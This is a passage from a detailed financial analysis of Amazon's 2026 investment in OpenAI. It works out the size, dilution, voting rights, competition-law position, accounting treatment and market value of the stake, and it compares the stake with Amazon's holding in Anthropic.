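If paying at once meant giving up 29 months' interest, or $2.37 billion, a 22% chance of losing that right by waiting would have been enough to make it the better choice. If it meant giving up only six months' interest, or $0.49 billion, the chance needed would have been just under 5%. The real thresholds would be higher, because these leave out the value of being able to decline if the price fell. Outsiders cannot estimate the actual chance because the contract is unpublished.

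As long as the commitment remained in force, Amazon could have bought the same shares at the same price in November and kept the interest earned in the meantime. The rise in OpenAI's valuation by November therefore does not show that Amazon gained by paying in July.

Amazon may also have wanted to own the shares sooner. Until it made the later payments, it held only 30% of the 72.7 million shares it had agreed to buy. It would get any votes attached to the rest, and any right to be repaid before common shareholders, only when OpenAI issued those shares. Amazon did not have to pay early to be protected if OpenAI sold shares at a lower price, and buying in July did not make the lock-up after an IPO end sooner.

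OpenAI's need for money is well documented, but there is little evidence of whether it influenced Amazon. In February The Decoder reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of cash use by $111 billion. Amazon's $35 billion would cover just under a third of that increase. OpenAI could not demand the money without a trigger, but Amazon had its own reasons to help. It already owned OpenAI shares that had cost it $15 billion, and it had a multiyear contract to sell OpenAI cloud services. A cash shortage at OpenAI could have reduced the value of both.

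## How to work out the size of Amazon's stake

The figure of about 5% comes from the Financial Times, and Amazon declined to comment on it. 张's summary of the report gives no source for the number. The price Amazon paid suggests a stake of 5.9%. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the difference of 0.9 percentage points is worth more than $7 billion.

No public filing establishes the size of Amazon's stake. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 February and *Form 10-Q* (2026) of 30 April give dollar amounts and terms but no percentage. Its report of 31 July probably gave none either, because PYMNTS and 钛媒体 mention only the payments, and Amazon would have had little reason to withhold comment on a figure it had just published.

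OpenAI's S-1 would normally give the total number of shares and list the holders of more than 5% of each class of voting stock. But OpenAI filed it confidentially, and *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported on 8 June that the company had not decided when to list. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number of shares from the valuation.

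### The calculation

Amazon agreed to buy its shares in two blocks, and it now owns both:

21,812,252 + 50,895,254 = 72,707,506 shares

The valuation of a private company is normally the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares. Dividing the post-money valuation by Amazon's price of $687.69 therefore gives the number of shares, and Amazon's percentage follows:

$852 billion ÷ $687.69 = about 1.239 billion shares

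72.7 million ÷ 1.239 billion = 5.9%

About 1.062 billion of these shares existed before the round, and OpenAI created the other 177 million for the new investors.

Dividing the $50 billion investment by the $852 billion valuation is quicker and gives the same answer, 5.87%. It isn't an independent check, because both amounts are numbers of shares multiplied by $687.69, so the price cancels out. If OpenAI and its investors counted the shares in an unusual way when they agreed the valuation, both methods would be wrong by the same amount.

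At the $840 billion valuation first announced for the round, Amazon would own a slightly higher share, 5.95% of about 1.221 billion shares. The further $12 billion that other investors put in during March reduced Amazon's eventual stake by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Unissued shares do not count toward Amazon's holding or the total, so its stake reached 5.9% only when it made its last payment. If every other investor had already paid in full, Amazon owned 1.8% at the end of March ($15 billion of $817 billion) and 3.5% at the end of June ($28.7 billion of $830.7 billion). If some of the others still owed money in July, Amazon's stake was then slightly above 5.9%.

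### What could explain the lower figure

For Amazon to own exactly 5.0%, OpenAI would need many more shares than the valuation implies:

72,707,506 ÷ 0.05 = 1.454 billion shares

A count of 1.454 billion shares is 215 million, or 17%, more than 1.239 billion. At Amazon's price, a company with that many shares would be worth $1 trillion. Yet 张's summary gives a valuation of about $852 billion alongside the 5%. Five per cent of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, $7.4 billion less than Amazon had paid for its shares at that valuation. The 5% and the $852 billion cannot both be exact unless they are based on different share counts.

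Imprecise rounding could explain why 5.9% was reported as 5%. Ordinary rounding would give 6%, but a reporter could have dropped the decimal and written "about 5%", or a source could have spoken loosely. Insider Monkey wrote of "roughly" 5% and Mwachia of "an estimated" 5%, and neither gave a decimal, which lends this explanation some support.

**Options and warrants.** An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Young companies often give options to employees. A warrant is a similar right that a company usually gives to an investor or business partner. A fully diluted share count includes the shares that could come from both. Investors normally insist on this count when they agree a price, because otherwise they would end up with a smaller percentage than they paid for.

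If OpenAI's investors counted options and warrants in the valuation, the 1.239 billion shares already include them, and leaving them out would make Amazon's percentage larger. With 100 million unused options in the total, for example, Amazon would own 6.4% of the existing shares. Options and warrants can explain a figure of 5% only if the valuation left out some that the Financial Times or its source counted. Investors might leave out a warrant that takes effect only after a large rise in the share price, for example. The omitted options and warrants would have to cover about 215 million shares to explain the whole gap, and OpenAI has not published a fully diluted count that would show whether they do.

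OpenAI may have issued shares after the round, between April and July, to pay employees or buy other companies, but the effect on Amazon's stake was probably small. Issuing $10 billion worth at $687.69 a share would have added 14.5 million shares and reduced the stake from 5.87% to 5.80%. To reduce it to 5.0%, OpenAI would have needed to issue about $148 billion worth in four months, more than it sold in the entire round. The Financial Times was still using the March valuation in early August, which suggests that OpenAI had not completed another large sale at a new price.

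The published letter does not include the ratio at which Amazon's preferred shares will convert into common stock. The ratio usually starts at one for one, but a different ratio would not by itself change Amazon's percentage. If each preferred share converted into two common shares, for example, each common share would have been worth half of $687.69 in the round. The $852 billion valuation would then represent 2.478 billion common shares, and Amazon would have 145.4 million of them, which is again 5.9%. A change in the ratio after the round could alter the percentage, but the usual adjustments give preferred shareholders more common stock, which would raise Amazon's stake.

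Loose rounding is therefore the simplest explanation, and a wider count of options and warrants is the main alternative. If the Financial Times saw OpenAI's list of shareholders, its figure might be better than any estimate from the valuation, but 张's summary does not mention such a list. Without one, 5.9% is a better estimate of what Amazon bought than "about 5%".

The share price in a later round would help to decide between the two share counts. At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, new shares would sell for about $1,009 each if OpenAI already had 1.239 billion shares, and about $860 if it had 1.454 billion. Investors in that round would know the price, and any that had to publish their holdings might disclose it.

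### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Calculation | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the pre-money valuation | $50 billion ÷ $730 billion | 6.8% |
| Dividing the price paid by a later valuation | $50 billion ÷ $1.25 trillion | 4.0% |
| Treating a share of the value as a share of the votes | 5.9% of the value = 5.9% of the votes | 5.9% of the votes |

The 6.8% is too high because the pre-money valuation leaves out the new shares.

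The 4.0% figure comes from dividing the $50 billion Amazon paid, at the valuation agreed in February, by the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November. A rise in the share price increases the value of Amazon's holding and of the whole company by the same proportion, so Amazon's percentage stays the same. A reader who relied on the 4.0% figure would wrongly conclude that Amazon had lost almost a third of its stake.

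Comparing two shareholders' stakes at different dates causes a similar error. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* gives Microsoft a 27% stake in October 2025, before the round diluted existing holders. Comparing that with Amazon's 5.9% exaggerates Microsoft's lead. The new shares would have reduced 27% to about 23%, not counting any shares Microsoft bought in the round.

Amazon's percentage of OpenAI's votes may differ from its percentage of the value, because a company can issue shares with no votes. The letter refers to a second class of OpenAI stock called "Series C-NV", and "NV" probably stands for nonvoting. Amazon bought the ordinary Series C. Its April report described its Anthropic shares as "nonvoting preferred stock" but did not describe its OpenAI shares as nonvoting, which suggests that they carry votes. If a fifth of all OpenAI shares had no votes and each of the others had one,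 Amazon's 5.9% of the shares would give it 7.3% of the votes. The actual figure depends on terms that Amazon did not publish.

### How a new round would dilute the stake

Suppose OpenAI raises $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and Amazon buys none of the new shares. The post-money valuation is $1.27 trillion. The existing shares make up $1.25 trillion of that, or 98.4%, so each existing holder keeps 98.4% of its former percentage:

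5.87% × 1.25 ÷ 1.27 = 5.78%

5.00% × 1.25 ÷ 1.27 = 4.92%

The share count gives the same answer for the larger stake. At about $1,009 a share, $20 billion buys 19.8 million new shares and brings the total to 1.259 billion. Amazon still has 72.7 million shares, or 5.78% of the total.

This much dilution is too little to explain the gap between 5.9% and 5%. OpenAI would have to raise about $217 billion from other investors at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion to dilute Amazon's stake from 5.87% to 5.0%.

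To keep its percentage in the $20 billion round, Amazon would have to buy 5.87% of the new shares, for about $1.2 billion. Large investors in private companies often have a right to do this, usually under an investors' rights agreement. The letter required Amazon to join an "IRA", which is probably such an agreement. Amazon did not attach it to the 8-K, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon has the right to buy.

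### What the anti-dilution clause protects against

Section 3.2 of the letter, headed "Anti-Dilution Protection", only gives the shares in Amazon's commitment any adjustment that other Series C shares receive when OpenAI sells stock at a lower price. It does not guarantee Amazon's percentage stake.

A new round at $1.25 trillion would reduce Amazon's percentage but would not normally lead to an adjustment under the clause, because the price per share would be higher than Amazon's $687.69 whether OpenAI had 1.239 billion shares or 1.454 billion. Companies also commonly exempt shares issued as employees' pay from such clauses, even when those shares are cheap.

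The amount of protection in a cheaper round depends on a formula in OpenAI's certificate of designation, the document that sets out the rights of Series C stock. Amazon did not publish it. Many American companies use a weighted average, which lowers the conversion price only slightly if the company sells few new shares:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + new shares actually sold)

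Suppose OpenAI had this formula, its preferred stock converted one for one, and it sold $20 billion of new shares at $500. It would issue 40 million shares, while the same money would have bought only 29.1 million at $687.69. With the shares in millions, the calculation is:

$687.69 × (1,238.9 + 29.1) ÷ (1,238.9 + 40.0) = about $682

Amazon's 72.7 million preferred shares would now convert into 73.3 million common shares. Without the adjustment, its stake would fall from 5.87% to 5.69%. With it, the stake would fall to 5.73%, assuming the whole $122 billion round consisted of Series C stock and no older class received an adjustment. The adjustment would therefore make up only about a quarter of the loss.

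A rarer and much stronger version, called a full ratchet, would lower the conversion price all the way to $500. Amazon would then receive 100 million common shares and own 7.4% of the company, more than before the sale. Shareholders without this protection would own a smaller percentage as a result.

Which formula applies, if any, depends on the unpublished certificate.

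## Who else owns OpenAI, and what a holder of Amazon's size can decide

Amazon is probably OpenAI's fourth-largest owner, after Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank. Its 5.9% stake gives it no say in who the directors are, because the Foundation alone appoints them. Amazon has more say in a few narrower matters, such as changes to the rights of Series C stock, but its supply and sales contracts probably give it more influence than its shares do.

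### The owners after the 2026 round

OpenAI has not published a full list of its shareholders. The percentages usually cited date from its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft then owned 27%, according to Nolan's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation owned 26%, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan. Other investors, employees and former employees owned the remaining 47%.

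Both percentages are older than the dilution of 2026, which left a holder that bought no new shares with about 86% of its former percentage:

Microsoft: 27% × 730 ÷ 852 = 23.1%

Foundation: 26% × 730 ÷ 852 = 22.3%

Microsoft's own reports seem to contradict this. They put its stake at about 27% on 31 December 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and again on 31 March 2026, the day the round closed, according to a post on bubbles.town. This may be partly because some investors had not yet paid by that day. But Microsoft cannot have kept 27% once everyone had paid, because it would have had to buy 27% of the new shares, for about $33 billion. It did take part in the round (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026), but it and two dozen institutions together supplied less than $9 billion. Even if Microsoft had supplied all of that, its stake would be no more than 24.2%.

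Some evidence also supports the lower figure for the Foundation's stake. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion. At the $852 billion valuation, a 22.3% stake is worth $190 billion and a 26% stake $222 billion.

The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares, which takes effect if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, probably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. If the $852 billion valuation left out the warrant and the Financial Times's source counted it, that could explain some of the gap between 5.9% and the reported 5%.

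The most detailed figures for SoftBank and Nvidia come from a table of owners that the investor Sheel Mohnot posted on X in early April. Parameter called the table confidential but said it seemed to have been compiled from public information. The table lists Microsoft's holding at $228 billion, which is 26.8% of $852 billion and so ignores the dilution. It lists SoftBank's holding at $99.3 billion, bought for $64.6 billion, with a gain of "over $50B", but those two amounts imply a gain of only $34.7 billion. A gain of $50 billion would put the holding at $114.6 billion, so SoftBank's stake is about 12% or 13%, depending on which figure is used.

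| Owner | Latest reported figure | Estimate after the round | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27%, October 2025 (Nolan); still 27% at 31 March 2026 (bubbles.town) | 23–24% | $11.8 billion by 31 March 2026, of $13 billion committed |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, October 2025 (Not For Private Gain) | 22% | None |
| SoftBank | Holding worth $99.3 billion, April 2026 (Parameter) | 12–13% | $64.6 billion |
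| Amazon | About 5%, July 2026 (Insider Monkey, citing the Financial Times) | 5.9% | $50 billion |
| Nvidia | Holding worth $29.6 billion, April 2026 (Parameter) | 3.5% | $30.1 billion |
| Employees, former employees and all other investors | No separate figure from OpenAI | About a third | Unknown |

The estimates assume that every investor in the round has paid in full. The last row is what remains after the others. It does not include Sam Altman, who, according to Parameter, owns no shares. The $11 billion OpenAI took in in November would reduce Amazon's stake from 5.87% to about 5.82%.

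### Whether Amazon's investment is the largest

SoftBank has invested more in OpenAI than Amazon has, but over more than one round. OpenAI's February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), lists $30 billion from SoftBank. If SoftBank's $64.6 billion total includes that full amount, it had invested $34.6 billion before. Much of the earlier money presumably went into the 2025 round, which SoftBank led and which had raised $41 billion from all investors by the end of that year, according to Daiwa Institute of Research.

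Amazon's $50 billion is larger than that entire round, so it is the most any investor has put into OpenAI in a single round. Only one investor has put in more across all rounds.

Amazon paid almost four times Microsoft's $13 billion commitment for about a quarter of Microsoft's percentage, because Microsoft invested when OpenAI was worth much less. At the $852 billion valuation, Microsoft's 23.1% stake is worth $197 billion, or 15 times its commitment. The 17-fold return that Parameter gave for Microsoft is based on the undiluted percentage.

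Amazon's investment in OpenAI is one of the largest AI investments ever if "investment" means buying shares in an AI developer. The claim would be wrong for AI spending in general, since OpenAI's promise in February to buy a further $100 billion of services from AWS is twice as large.

### How the Foundation controls the board

Control of OpenAI depends on its Class N common stock, which belongs to the Foundation. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors and can also remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and in return the state did not object to the restructuring. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, obtained the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

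OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the public mission in its charter
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue shares that vote in the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock, mainly when OpenAI uses it to buy other companies
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

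These powers do not depend on how much of OpenAI the Foundation owns. Its economic stake fell from 26% to about 22% in the 2026 round, but it kept the same right to appoint directors. An investor could buy more than half of OpenAI's other shares without gaining that right.

Amazon could not have bought control of OpenAI unless the Foundation had agreed to give it up. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argued that big technology companies have stopped short of controlling stakes in AI developers "only because that would actually raise red flags". Fear of regulators may well be one reason.

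Shareholders have one power over the board, which is to remove directors. Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, this takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements.

Amazon's votes would rarely decide the outcome. Suppose every share carries one vote. If the Foundation opposed a removal, its supporters would need 66.7% out of the remaining 77.7%, or about 86% of all the other shares. Amazon could not block a removal even with the Foundation's help:

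22.3% + 5.9% = 28.2%, less than the one-third needed

The Foundation and Microsoft together have more than 45%, which is enough. Their actual voting percentages may differ, since OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its shares have votes.

The Foundation controls the company, but their boards consist almost entirely of the same people. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was the only director on the Foundation's board who was not also on the company's. OpenAI had promised a second such director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, but had not yet named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Because the directors largely oversee themselves, the Foundation is a weaker check on the company, but shareholders such as Amazon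 do not gain power as a result.

The Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee could therefore hold back a model that Amazon was ready to sell on AWS, and no shareholder vote could release it. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee is strong enough, because its members are part-time and there is no public sign that it has its own staff.

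### What Amazon's shares let it vote on

Amazon's Series C shares probably carry votes, unlike Series C-NV shares, but the document that sets out the voting rights is not public.

If its shares carry votes, Amazon could vote on the decisions that Delaware law gives to shareholders, including most mergers, a sale of nearly all the company's assets, and most changes to its charter. Approval normally takes a majority of the voting power, so Amazon's 5.9% could affect only a close vote. A sale of OpenAI would also need the Foundation's consent.

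Amazon has much more weight among the holders of Series C. Delaware law generally gives a series of shares a separate vote if a charter amendment would harm that series and leave the rest of its class unaffected. If the whole $122 billion round consisted of Series C and Series C-NV, and the two voted together, Amazon's part would be:

$50 billion ÷ $122 billion = 41%

Amazon could not block such an amendment alone, but it could with either SoftBank or Nvidia, each of which bought about 25% of the round. The most valuable right at stake is probably the priority that preferred shareholders usually have if the company does badly. Amazon would lose that priority in an IPO, when its preferred shares convert into common stock.

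In Delaware, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Amazon's stake is large enough for it to sue alone, though it may have been just below 2% at the end of March, when Amazon had paid only $15 billion. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in the result.

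### Board seats, observers and information

The published letter does not give Amazon a seat on OpenAI's board or an observer, who would attend meetings without voting. Amazon may have these rights under the Investment Letter or an investors' rights agreement that likely exists, but neither document is public.

Giving Amazon an ordinary right to appoint a director would conflict with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. OpenAI could still have promised that the Foundation would consider a candidate from Amazon. But most of OpenAI's directors must be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgement, and an Amazon executive would be unlikely to qualify as independent.

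A board observer would be easier to arrange. Microsoft had one on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from late 2023 until it gave up the position in July 2024. An observer sees much of what the directors see, which would be sensitive in Amazon's case because it develops its own AI models and is a large investor in Anthropic.

Investors' rights agreements commonly entitle large shareholders to regular financial statements, but it is not public whether Amazon receives them from OpenAI. The commitment letter required OpenAI to send Amazon notices, but these were for the purchase of the remaining shares, so the letter has given Amazon no regular information about OpenAI since July.

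The letter also defines an "affiliate" as a person or company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. OpenAI and Amazon agreed that the OpenAI Foundation was an affiliate of OpenAI, and that investing in OpenAI did not by itself make Amazon, Microsoft, SoftBank or Nvidia affiliates. These terms show how the two companies saw their relationship, but they would not bind a court or a competition authority.

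### Influence through contracts

Amazon is one of many shareholders and has no right to direct OpenAI's business, but its contracts give it influence that doesn't depend on its shares. It supplies OpenAI with computing power and can negotiate over prices, capacity and delivery, which affect how many users OpenAI can serve and how soon it can train a model. OpenAI also depends on AWS for some of its sales, because AWS sells OpenAI's products to its own customers.

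The commitment letter names the joint collaboration agreement and an "AWS Private Pricing Addendum", which presumably sets the prices OpenAI pays for cloud services. Neither document is public.

Until Amazon finished paying, the investment strengthened its position in the commercial relationship, because up to $35 billion depended on the two hidden conditions about commercial agreements. Amazon made the last payment in July and now owns all the shares it was due, so it has lost that leverage unless an unpublished agreement preserves something similar.

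Microsoft's experience suggests that contracts can matter more than shares. As far as the public terms show, its 27% stake did not give it the right to appoint OpenAI's directors or veto Amazon's investment. But its cloud contract appears to have delayed the remaining $35 billion of that investment.

OpenAI also has influence over Amazon, because it is such a large customer that AWS has reason to be careful about using its own bargaining power.

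### Competition law

Amazon blacked out the definition of the regulatory approvals its purchases required, so the letter does not show which authorities were involved or whether any of them examined the deal in detail. Amazon could have waived the closing condition requiring these approvals, but it would still have needed any that the law required. Its completed purchase therefore suggests that it had those approvals by 31 July.

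In the United States, a company that buys voting stock above a minimum value normally has to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before it completes the purchase. Amazon's payments were far above that minimum, but stock counts as voting stock under this rule only if its holder can vote for directors, either now or after converting it.

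Since the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, Amazon's shares may fall outside the notification rule. But the agreement with the California Attorney General makes an exception for Class B common stock, which implies that those shares have some kind of vote in the election of directors. If Amazon's preferred stock converts into Class B, Amazon may have had to notify the agencies. An exemption for purely passive holdings of up to 10% would probably not have applied, because the agencies do not normally regard a competitor as a passive investor. The agencies keep notifications confidential, so Amazon may have notified them even though there is no public record of it.

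A holding of 5.9% is less likely to count as a merger in Europe. The European Union's merger rules require a lasting change of control. The British test also covers "material influence" over a company's policy, which can come from a smaller stake combined with other rights. In 2024, the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025, the British authority reached the same result on Microsoft and OpenAI, accepting that Microsoft had material influence but finding that this had not grown into control. None of these decisions covers Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares.

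In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined more than the size of the stakes in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained various combinations of shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and rights to be consulted or to some exclusivity. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some of the investors could see confidential technical and business information.

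The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud suppliers and for other companies to obtain computing power and skilled workers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The report describes contracts from before Amazon invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated theirs twice. Its approach still applies to Amazon's deal, which combines shares, a large cloud contract and exclusive distribution of one product. The public documents do not show whether Amazon also has the rights to consultation and confidential information that the staff found in the contracts they studied.

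The best-documented official limits on OpenAI's owners since that report come from charity law. Under the October 2025 agreement, the Foundation must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI or to any amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. An IPO could test this arrangement, and in September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its Class N powers after a listing.

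## What the stake is worth, and how it appears in Amazon's accounts

Amazon's OpenAI shares are worth about $73 billion at the valuation reported for OpenAI's November 2026 funding round, $23 billion more than Amazon paid. Amazon's accounts probably still showed the shares at their $50 billion cost at the end of September, because Amazon raises the figure only when a sale establishes a new price. Amazon cannot easily turn the shares into cash while OpenAI remains private.

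### How a company values shares that have no market price

Private shares, unlike listed ones, have no market price to look up at the end of each quarter. If the owner has little influence over the business, US accounting rules let the owner either estimate the shares' value every quarter or start from what it paid and change that amount only for specific reasons.

In its report of 30 April, Amazon described the second method for its OpenAI shares. Amazon records the shares at cost and adjusts the amount if it observes a genuine sale of the same or similar OpenAI shares at a new price. It must also write the shares down if there is evidence that they have lost value, such as a serious decline in OpenAI's business, even if nobody has sold any. Rumoured valuations and analysts' estimates do not change the recorded amount. Adjustments and write-downs both count towards Amazon's profit.

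The investor in the bakery chain, for example, would first record its 200 shares at the $2 million it paid. When the chain later sold new shares at $12,000 each, the investor would raise the recorded value to $2.4 million and report $400,000 of income, although it had received no money. If the new shares carried better rights than the old ones, the investor would have to adjust the value of its own shares for the difference.

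Accountants usually presume that an owner with at least 20% of the votes has significant influence. An owner with significant influence normally uses the equity method instead, reporting its share of the other company's profit or loss each quarter. Microsoft has accounted for its OpenAI stake this way, so OpenAI's losses have reduced Microsoft's profit. Those losses reduce Amazon's profit only if they are bad enough to require a write-down.

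### The amount in the accounts

Amazon's April report gives no separate figure for OpenAI, but the totals are enough to work one out. On 31 March, Amazon carried its shares in private companies at $48.1 billion, excluding those under the equity method. Anthropic preferred stock made up $32.0 billion of this. If OpenAI stood at its cost of $15.0 billion, the remainder for all other companies was:

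$48.1 billion − $32.0 billion − $15.0 billion = $1.1 billion

At the end of 2025, before Amazon owned any OpenAI shares, the remainder was $1.4 billion. The two amounts are close, so Amazon had almost certainly recorded its OpenAI shares at cost.

The later amounts are less certain. OpenAI is not known to have sold shares at a new price between April and September, so the carrying amount should have risen only with Amazon's payments. Amazon's third-quarter results support this. Operating income was $28.1 billion and net income was $20.7 billion (Amazon, 2026). The difference is 26% of operating income, roughly what Amazon would owe in tax. A gain of $20 billion or more on OpenAI would have made net income much higher.

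| Date in 2026 | Total paid for OpenAI shares | Likely amount in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 30 June | $28.7 billion | $28.7 billion |
| 30 September | $50.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
| 31 December | $50.0 billion, if Amazon bought no more | About $73 billion, if Amazon applies the November price |

The amount Amazon could lose did not grow in the same way. Amazon wrote in April that its maximum loss on such investments is generally the carrying amount plus any money it has promised. For OpenAI, that was already $50 billion in March, with $15 billion in shares Amazon held and $35 billion in shares it had promised to buy.

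The November round should affect Amazon's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027. If Amazon judges the new shares similar enough to those it holds, it will report a pre-tax gain of about $23 billion. *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* (Thrift, 2026) cites $15.9 billion of tax in the first half of the year, mainly on upward adjustments to the Anthropic investment. Those adjustments totaled roughly $66 billion, implying a tax rate of about 24%. At that rate, the OpenAI gain would add almost $18 billion to net income, nearly as much as Amazon's third-quarter profit.

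### The round of November 2026

OpenAI received $11 billion from investors on 6 November, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The sources did not name the investors. OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks, for a total of $20 billion.

OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and reportedly had trouble finding buyers for the full $20 billion, perhaps partly because of doubts about its revenue. In October the Financial Times put OpenAI's net annualised revenue at $50 billion, up 77% in a year, and AI stocks fell because investors had believed the figure was much higher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year, then picked up after a model launch in June.

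Even so, $1.25 trillion is 47% more than the March valuation of $852 billion. Revenue appears to have grown faster. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion a year, so investors were paying about 36 times annual revenue, compared with about 25 times in November. The comparison is rough because the Financial Times revenue figure is "net" and may leave out some revenue that OpenAI counted in March.

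It is not confirmed whether the $1.25 trillion is OpenAI's value before the new money (pre-money) or after it. Deutscher wrote that the deal was expected to value OpenAI at that amount, which could mean either. The difference changes the value of Amazon's stake by only about $1 billion.

### What the stake is worth at the new price

If the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money and OpenAI issued no shares between the two rounds, the value of every existing share rose in proportion to the valuation:

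$50 billion × $1,250 billion ÷ $852 billion = $73.4 billion

This corresponds to about $1,009 for each of Amazon's 72.7 million shares, compared with the $687.69 it paid. Other assumptions give lower values.

| Assumption | Price per share | Value of Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion excludes the new money | $1,009 | $73.4 billion |
| It includes the $11 billion received | $1,000 | $72.7 billion |
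| It includes a full $20 billion | $993 | $72.2 billion |
| It excludes the new money, but OpenAI had issued 2% more shares since March | $989 | $71.9 billion |
| It excludes the new money, and Amazon owned exactly 5% of OpenAI | $860 | $62.5 billion |

Amazon's gain depends far more on the size of its stake than on how the new money is treated. If the Financial Times's figure of 5% is exact, the gain is $12.5 billion, little more than half of the $23.4 billion in the first row.

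At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI first wanted, Amazon's stake would have been worth $82.2 billion, almost $9 billion more than at the lower valuation. With the share count in the first row, the valuation would have to fall by more than 32%, back below $852 billion, for the stake to be worth less than Amazon paid.

### Why the $73 billion is not cash

The November price comes from a small sale, in which investors paid $11 billion, less than 1% of the valuation. Amazon's holding is more than six times as large as what they bought. If OpenAI struggled to sell $20 billion of shares at this price, Amazon would probably have to accept a lower one to sell its $73 billion.

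The November shares may also have better rights than Amazon's, but OpenAI has not published their terms. The $1.25 trillion valuation applies their price, $1,009, to every other share. If the November shares must be repaid before Series C in a sale of the company, part of that price pays for the protection, and Amazon's shares are worth somewhat less than $1,009.

Amazon's own preferred stock probably offers some protection too. If another company bought OpenAI for $400 billion, Amazon's 5.9% would bring it about $23.5 billion as common stock. If the preferred stock carries the usual right to be repaid first, and no other class ranks ahead of it, Amazon could instead recover its full $50 billion. Until an IPO, that right would make the stake less risky than the same number of common shares.

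The shares do not trade on an exchange, and private companies commonly restrict sales between investors. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher. Even then, Amazon expects a customary lock-up, according to 金融界, a Chinese financial news site that carried a summary of the July filing. Lock-ups, which bar existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing, often last 180 days. If OpenAI listed on 1 March 2027 with a lock-up of that length, Amazon could not sell until 28 August.

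Securities law would still apply after that, but it may not delay a sale for long. An investor that does not control a company can generally resell privately bought shares freely after a year. Amazon made its last purchase in July 2026, so it should have held all its shares for a year by August 2027.

OpenAI will probably need much more money in the meantime. The Information reported in July that OpenAI had over $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. If it has to sell shares below the November price to pay for some of these, Amazon's stake will lose value.

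### The larger gain on Anthropic

Amazon has invested less in Anthropic than in OpenAI but has made far more on it, at least on paper. By 30 June it had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Of this, $8 billion was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $10 billion was in nonvoting preferred stock bought in the second quarter. Amazon already held other preferred shares from notes that had converted earlier.

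Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $20 billion in further funding, of which $15 billion remained at the end of June. Anthropic can draw on it in stages, as Amazon delivers the computing capacity it has agreed to supply. In return, Amazon receives new notes, or common stock after Anthropic's IPO. The arrangement expires 30 months after the IPO, which took place on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, so Anthropic can draw on the money until May 2029.

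| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount Amazon has paid | $50 billion | $18 billion by 30 June 2026 |
| Further amount promised | None under the commitment letter | Up to $15 billion at 30 June 2026 |
| Amazon's stake | About 5.9% before the November round | 14.7% after the IPO; 23.8% if all notes convert |
| Public market for the shares | No | Since November 2026 |

If each company were worth $1 trillion, for example, 14.7% of Anthropic would be worth $147 billion and 23.8% would be worth $238 billion. Amazon's 5.9% of OpenAI would be worth $59 billion.

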